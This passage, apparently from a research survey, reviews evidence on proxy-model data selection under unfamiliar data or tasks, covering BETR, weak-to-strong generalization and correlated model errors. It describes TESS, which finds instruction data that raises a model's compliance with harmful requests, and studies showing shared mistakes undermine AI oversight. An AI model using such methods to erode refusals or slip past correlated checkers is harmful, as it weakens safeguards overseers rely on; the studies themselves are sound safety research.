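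## Selection when the data or the tasks are unfamiliar

Premise 4 is that the improvement from selected data extends to the tasks that matter, including unfamiliar ones. It can fail because of the data or the tasks.

Suppose a pool of data includes proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics, and the proxy was trained on almost none. It assigns a low probability to nearly every line, so sound and broken proofs get similarly high perplexities, and a filter that drops high-perplexity text removes both.

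Selection can fail when the tasks are unfamiliar, even if the data are familiar. Suppose a developer keeps the web text that most improves small models' scores on school science questions, trains a large model on it, and sells that model to law firms for reviewing contracts. The small models' scores may have ranked the text correctly for science, but the developer never tested whether the text helps with contracts.

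There is little direct evidence on proxy selection when the data or the tasks change, and most of it involves mild changes. In a full test, a small model and the target would each select data, and researchers would compare the results on kinds of task that guided neither selection. The closest studies each leave out part of this test.

### Tasks that did not guide the selection

The clearest results come from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Apple's study of BETR, a filter that picks web pages similar to the questions in chosen tests. BETR's small classifier is far weaker than the 7-billion-parameter models trained on the pages it selects. Mizrahi and colleagues used ten standard tests to guide one version of the filter and 39 different tests to guide another. The table compares both versions with DCLM-Baseline, a general filter that favours text like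 Reddit explanations and answers to instructions.

| Filter | Average on the ten tests | Average on the 39 others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guided by the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Guided by the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The filter guided by the ten tests was the best of the three on those tests and the worst on the other 39. Guiding the filter with a single test did more harm. In shorter training runs, five of the ten single-test filters gave a lower average on the ten tests than no filter. Filtering for LAMBADA alone lowered that average to 52.1, from 56.0 with no filter, and left MMLU at 26.2, about the score expected from guessing. Guiding the filter with the 39 other tests raised the average on the ten to 60.9, achieving nearly four fifths of the gain from targeting those ten directly.

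The classifier's weakness probably isn't the main cause of these losses. The researchers replaced it with a language model of 302 million parameters, which predicted the intended scores more accurately (82% against 75%), but the target then did slightly worse on the ten tests. They didn't try a selector as strong as the target, though.

The choice of guiding tests doesn't always matter this much. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), models with 3.33 billion parameters trained on text selected to suit BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA beat models trained on random text on those tests, by 1.2 points with one pool of text and 1.85 with another. Text selected for a separate group of tests helped about as much.

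For reasoning data, changing the test used to guide selection can change which examples are selected, even within one subject. The method in *DeGMatch* (2026) selected 10,000 worked solutions for each of five mathematics tests. On average, two selections had about 2,600 solutions in common (15% of all the solutions in either one). The selections for competition tests overlapped more with one another than with the selection for MATH500. Less overlap doesn't necessarily mean better selections, since another method's selections overlapped even less but didn't beat the best methods that don't use a guiding test.

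Specialised tasks may be most at risk. *Concepts or Skills?* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, found that general-purpose selection methods did well on average but tended to do worse on specialised tasks, including some that the papers introducing those methods hadn't reported. Small training runs also predict some tasks better than others. Khaddaj and colleagues, for example, found weaker agreement on SQuAD and TriviaQA. A proxy that is reliable on the test used to guide selection may therefore be unreliable on other tasks.

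A developer could avoid the problem by sampling the data at random, sometimes without worse results. In *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026), no method consistently beat random selection when the pool already matched the text the model was meant to learn. Random selection averaged 16.4 on eight tests of mathematics and science, and the other methods averaged between 14.3 and 17.5. Selection could help when the pool differed from the target text, but that is also when the developer most needs to know what the target is.

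### Data the selector has not seen

In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) tested a selector on a new data set and a larger model at the same time. They wanted to find the examples in ordinary instruction data that make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

The TESS method fine-tunes one copy of a model on the candidate data alone and another on the same data plus 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. The difference between the two copies' losses on an example shows how compatible the example is with refusing harmful requests. A separate network, the selector, then learns to predict this difference from the example's text, so it can also score examples from other data sets.

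The researchers tested the selector by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 examples with the lowest scores and measuring how often it then complied with harmful requests. A higher rate means the selector was better at finding harmful examples. The data sets were Alpaca and Dolly, and in the unseen case the selector was trained on one and scored the other. The paper gives the small model's results as percentages of the large model's, and the rates in the second row were calculated from those percentages.

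| Model used to train the selector | Compliance, same data set | Compliance, unseen data set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B (the target) | 59.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | about 46% | about 45% |
| None (random examples) | 28.4% | 28.4% |

On the unseen data set, the small model achieved 84% of the large model's result, or about 65% of its advantage over random selection. Moving to new data lowered the small model's result by only about a point, while selecting with the small model instead of the target lowered the result by 9 to 13 points. This is encouraging, but Alpaca and Dolly both consist mostly of everyday instructions, and the final tests used the same kind of harmful request as the 100 that guided the selector. We can't tell from this result what would happen with much less familiar data, such as Lean proofs for a model that has never read any.

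A further experiment shows that a selector can fail on new data with no sign of the problem on its training data. Du and colleagues mixed harmful examples with school mathematics, added an artificial feature that tended to appear with one of the two kinds, and reversed that association in the unseen data. Late in training, TESS identified the harmful examples with 99.6% accuracy on the data it had trained on and 85.0% on the unseen data. The accuracy of a selector trained with an older method fell from 76.0% to 32.4%. In practice, length could be such a feature. A selector might learn that long solutions are good, then be used on a data set in which the long solutions are mostly repetition.

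One possible safeguard is to measure how uncertain the proxy is. *σTransfer* (2026) describes a way to make a small network's uncertainty match a larger one's. In one test, a small network selected the prompts that the large one should answer by its usual method. It held back 86% to 88% of prompts from unfamiliar sources and let through 96% of familiar ones. If a proxy did as well on a pool in which 2% of the examples were unfamiliar, it would hold back less than 6% of the pool, and the target could score those examples itself. However, the test involved answering prompts, and choosing training data may be harder.

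### Weak models as teachers

There is more evidence on a related problem, in which a weak model supplies the answers that a stronger one trains on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They found that a strong model (the student) usually ends up better than the weak model (the teacher) whose labels it learned from. They measured the improvement as the performance gap recovered:

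PGR = (student trained on weak labels - weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels - weak teacher)

In one experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a student built on a much stronger network. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The student reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own best result, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 58%. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught it. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

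In the earlier experiments, the teacher labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested a teacher on unfamiliar data in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their AlexNet teacher had trained on clear photographs and then labelled corrupted ones, with 19 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and frost. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19.

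That count averages two versions of the experiment. The student did worse on 6 kinds of corruption when the researchers used a ready-made AlexNet, and on 14 when they retrained its final layer. The table shows accuracy on four kinds in the second version. RAVEN is the researchers' remedy.

| Corruption | Teacher | Student, teacher's labels | Student, RAVEN | Student, correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
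| Saturated colours | 44.3 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 60.1 |
| JPEG compression | 35.7 | 35.0 | 36.3 | 53.2 |
| Motion blur | 13.0 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 39.2 |
| Glass blur | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 31.8 |

The student's accuracy never fell more than about 2 points below its teacher's, but it missed a larger improvement that correct labels would have given it. About nine in ten of the teacher's labels for glass-blurred images were wrong, and correct ones would have raised the student's accuracy on those images to 31.8%.

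More natural changes in the data also lowered PGR. It averaged 1.8% on wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue scans from new hospitals and satellite images from different years, compared with about 61% on ordinary photographs. Students did better on text, recovering between 11% and 50% of the gap on product reviews from new reviewers and medical questions from another country's exams. The changes to the text may have been milder, or the students may have known more about the subject from pretraining.

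RAVEN uses several weak teachers. The student trains first on the examples that all the teachers label the same way. It then trains on all the examples, while the method gradually gives more weight to the teachers whose labels best match the student's own predictions. With three teachers, the average PGR on the three natural image sets was 16.1%, compared with 10.4% for averaging the teachers' labels, but most of the performance gap remained. RAVEN depends on the teachers making different mistakes. If they all mislabel an image in the same way, the student learns the mistake in the first step, and the second can't correct it.

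### Wrong labels and wrong selections

A proxy that selects data usually does less direct harm than one that labels it. Suppose a pool contains 900 algebra problems and 100 geometry problems, and the proxy is right about geometry half the time. If it labels the pool, the target trains on about 50 wrong geometry answers. If it selects from a pool that already has correct answers, at worst it leaves out all the geometry problems, and the target gets no better at geometry but keeps the ability it had.

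This advantage disappears when the proxy chooses between answers. If a pool has two solutions to each problem and the proxy picks the wrong one, the target trains on it just as if the proxy had written it.

Leaving out useful examples matters little if it happens at random. Suppose a pool of a million documents contains 20,000 on some unfamiliar subject, and the developer keeps 100,000 documents. Random selection keeps about 2,000 on the subject, so it still makes up 2% of the training data. A proxy that handles the subject poorly might keep only 200, or 0.2%. Keeping the same fraction of a pool ten times larger wouldn't restore the balance, because the proxy would reject the subject at the same rate. Rahman and colleagues' graph tasks are an extreme case of unfamiliar material, since their smaller models could solve none of them.

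Burns and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of such omissions in experiments where every training label was correct. They fine-tuned models on chess puzzles below a given difficulty rating and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, the researchers defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right, and kept the number of training examples fixed. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples, although large models trained only on easy ones often did well too. So a target can learn a fair amount from examples a weak model can handle, but less than it could from the full range.

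Keeping only the 5% to 20% of weak labels in which the teacher was most confident helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were. A likely reason is that filtering also discarded useful examples, and with better labels there were fewer errors to remove.

### When models make the same mistakes

A developer who has no correct answers for unfamiliar data might use a second model to check the proxy's choices. This helps more if the two models make different mistakes.

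Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree just because both are usually right. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. An earlier measure, error consistency, therefore counts only the agreement beyond what accuracy predicts:

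similarity = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, the similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Zero means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. The new score, CAPA, keeps this formula but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that models give to each option. For a question with options *o*, the observed agreement is

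sum over *o* of p_1(*o*) × p_2(*o*)

averaged over all questions. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked options at random according to its own probabilities.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The comparison doesn't cover a weak proxy and a much stronger target, which would fall in different groups, but it suggests that replacing a weak checker with a stronger one may bring less independence than a developer expects.

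They also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the teacher's, with a correlation of -0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy between the two models, and after allowing for that gap it was -0.35. The researchers note that they haven't shown similarity to be the cause.

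This is partly because the teacher knew things the student didn't. After training on the teacher's labels, the student correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right and that the student would have got wrong even after training on correct labels. A teacher can therefore be useful because it differs from the student, but a proxy used for selection adds no knowledge of its own and has to predict which data will help the target. That may be why proxies from another model family tended to do worse in *SPICE*.

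Other studies find shared mistakes too:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
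- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models' forecasts. For human forecasters, it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate the effect. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) traced the largest pattern in 24 models' errors not explained by overall skill to a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The forecasting result doesn't have this problem.

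When two models make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose two models each decide whether an example is worth keeping. The table shows how often they would agree, and how often they would be right when they do, if each is right 80% of the time on familiar data and 60% on unfamiliar data. In the "shared" rows, each model is wrong alone on only 5% of examples, and the other model shares the rest of its mistakes.

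| Data | Mistakes | Models agree | Right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Independent | 68% | 94% |
| Familiar | Shared | 90% | 83% |
| Unfamiliar | Independent | 52% | 69% |
| Unfamiliar | Shared | 90% | 61% |

If the models make independent mistakes, they agree less often on unfamiliar data, which would warn the developer. If they share mistakes, they agree on 90% of examples whether or not the data is familiar, and their agreement makes each decision barely more trustworthy than a single model's judgement. A high rank correlation between a proxy and its target has the same weakness, since both scores may partly reflect something else, such as length.

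Adding more models doesn't solve the problem, as Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of models. Write each weak model's answer as the truth plus an error:

*g*_j = *f* + *e*_j

Each proxy's rating of a document is the true value *f* plus that proxy's error. If *f* were higher by any amount *h* and every error were lower by *h*, the ratings would be the same, so *h* can't be determined from the ratings or the differences between them. If three proxies rate a document 6, 7 and 8, its true value could be 7, or it could be 2 with every proxy rating it at least 4 too high.

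Li and Cai also show that a weak model's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are. A student learns only those of its teachers' errors that it can represent, so two groups of teachers can have the same average squared error of 5, yet one can leave a student with an error of 3 and the other with an error of 6. A few correct labels can supply the missing information, and the number needed depends on how many weak models the developer is choosing between, not on the size of the student's representation. The proof covers students that learn linearly from their labels, so it doesn't establish how many correct labels a language model would need.
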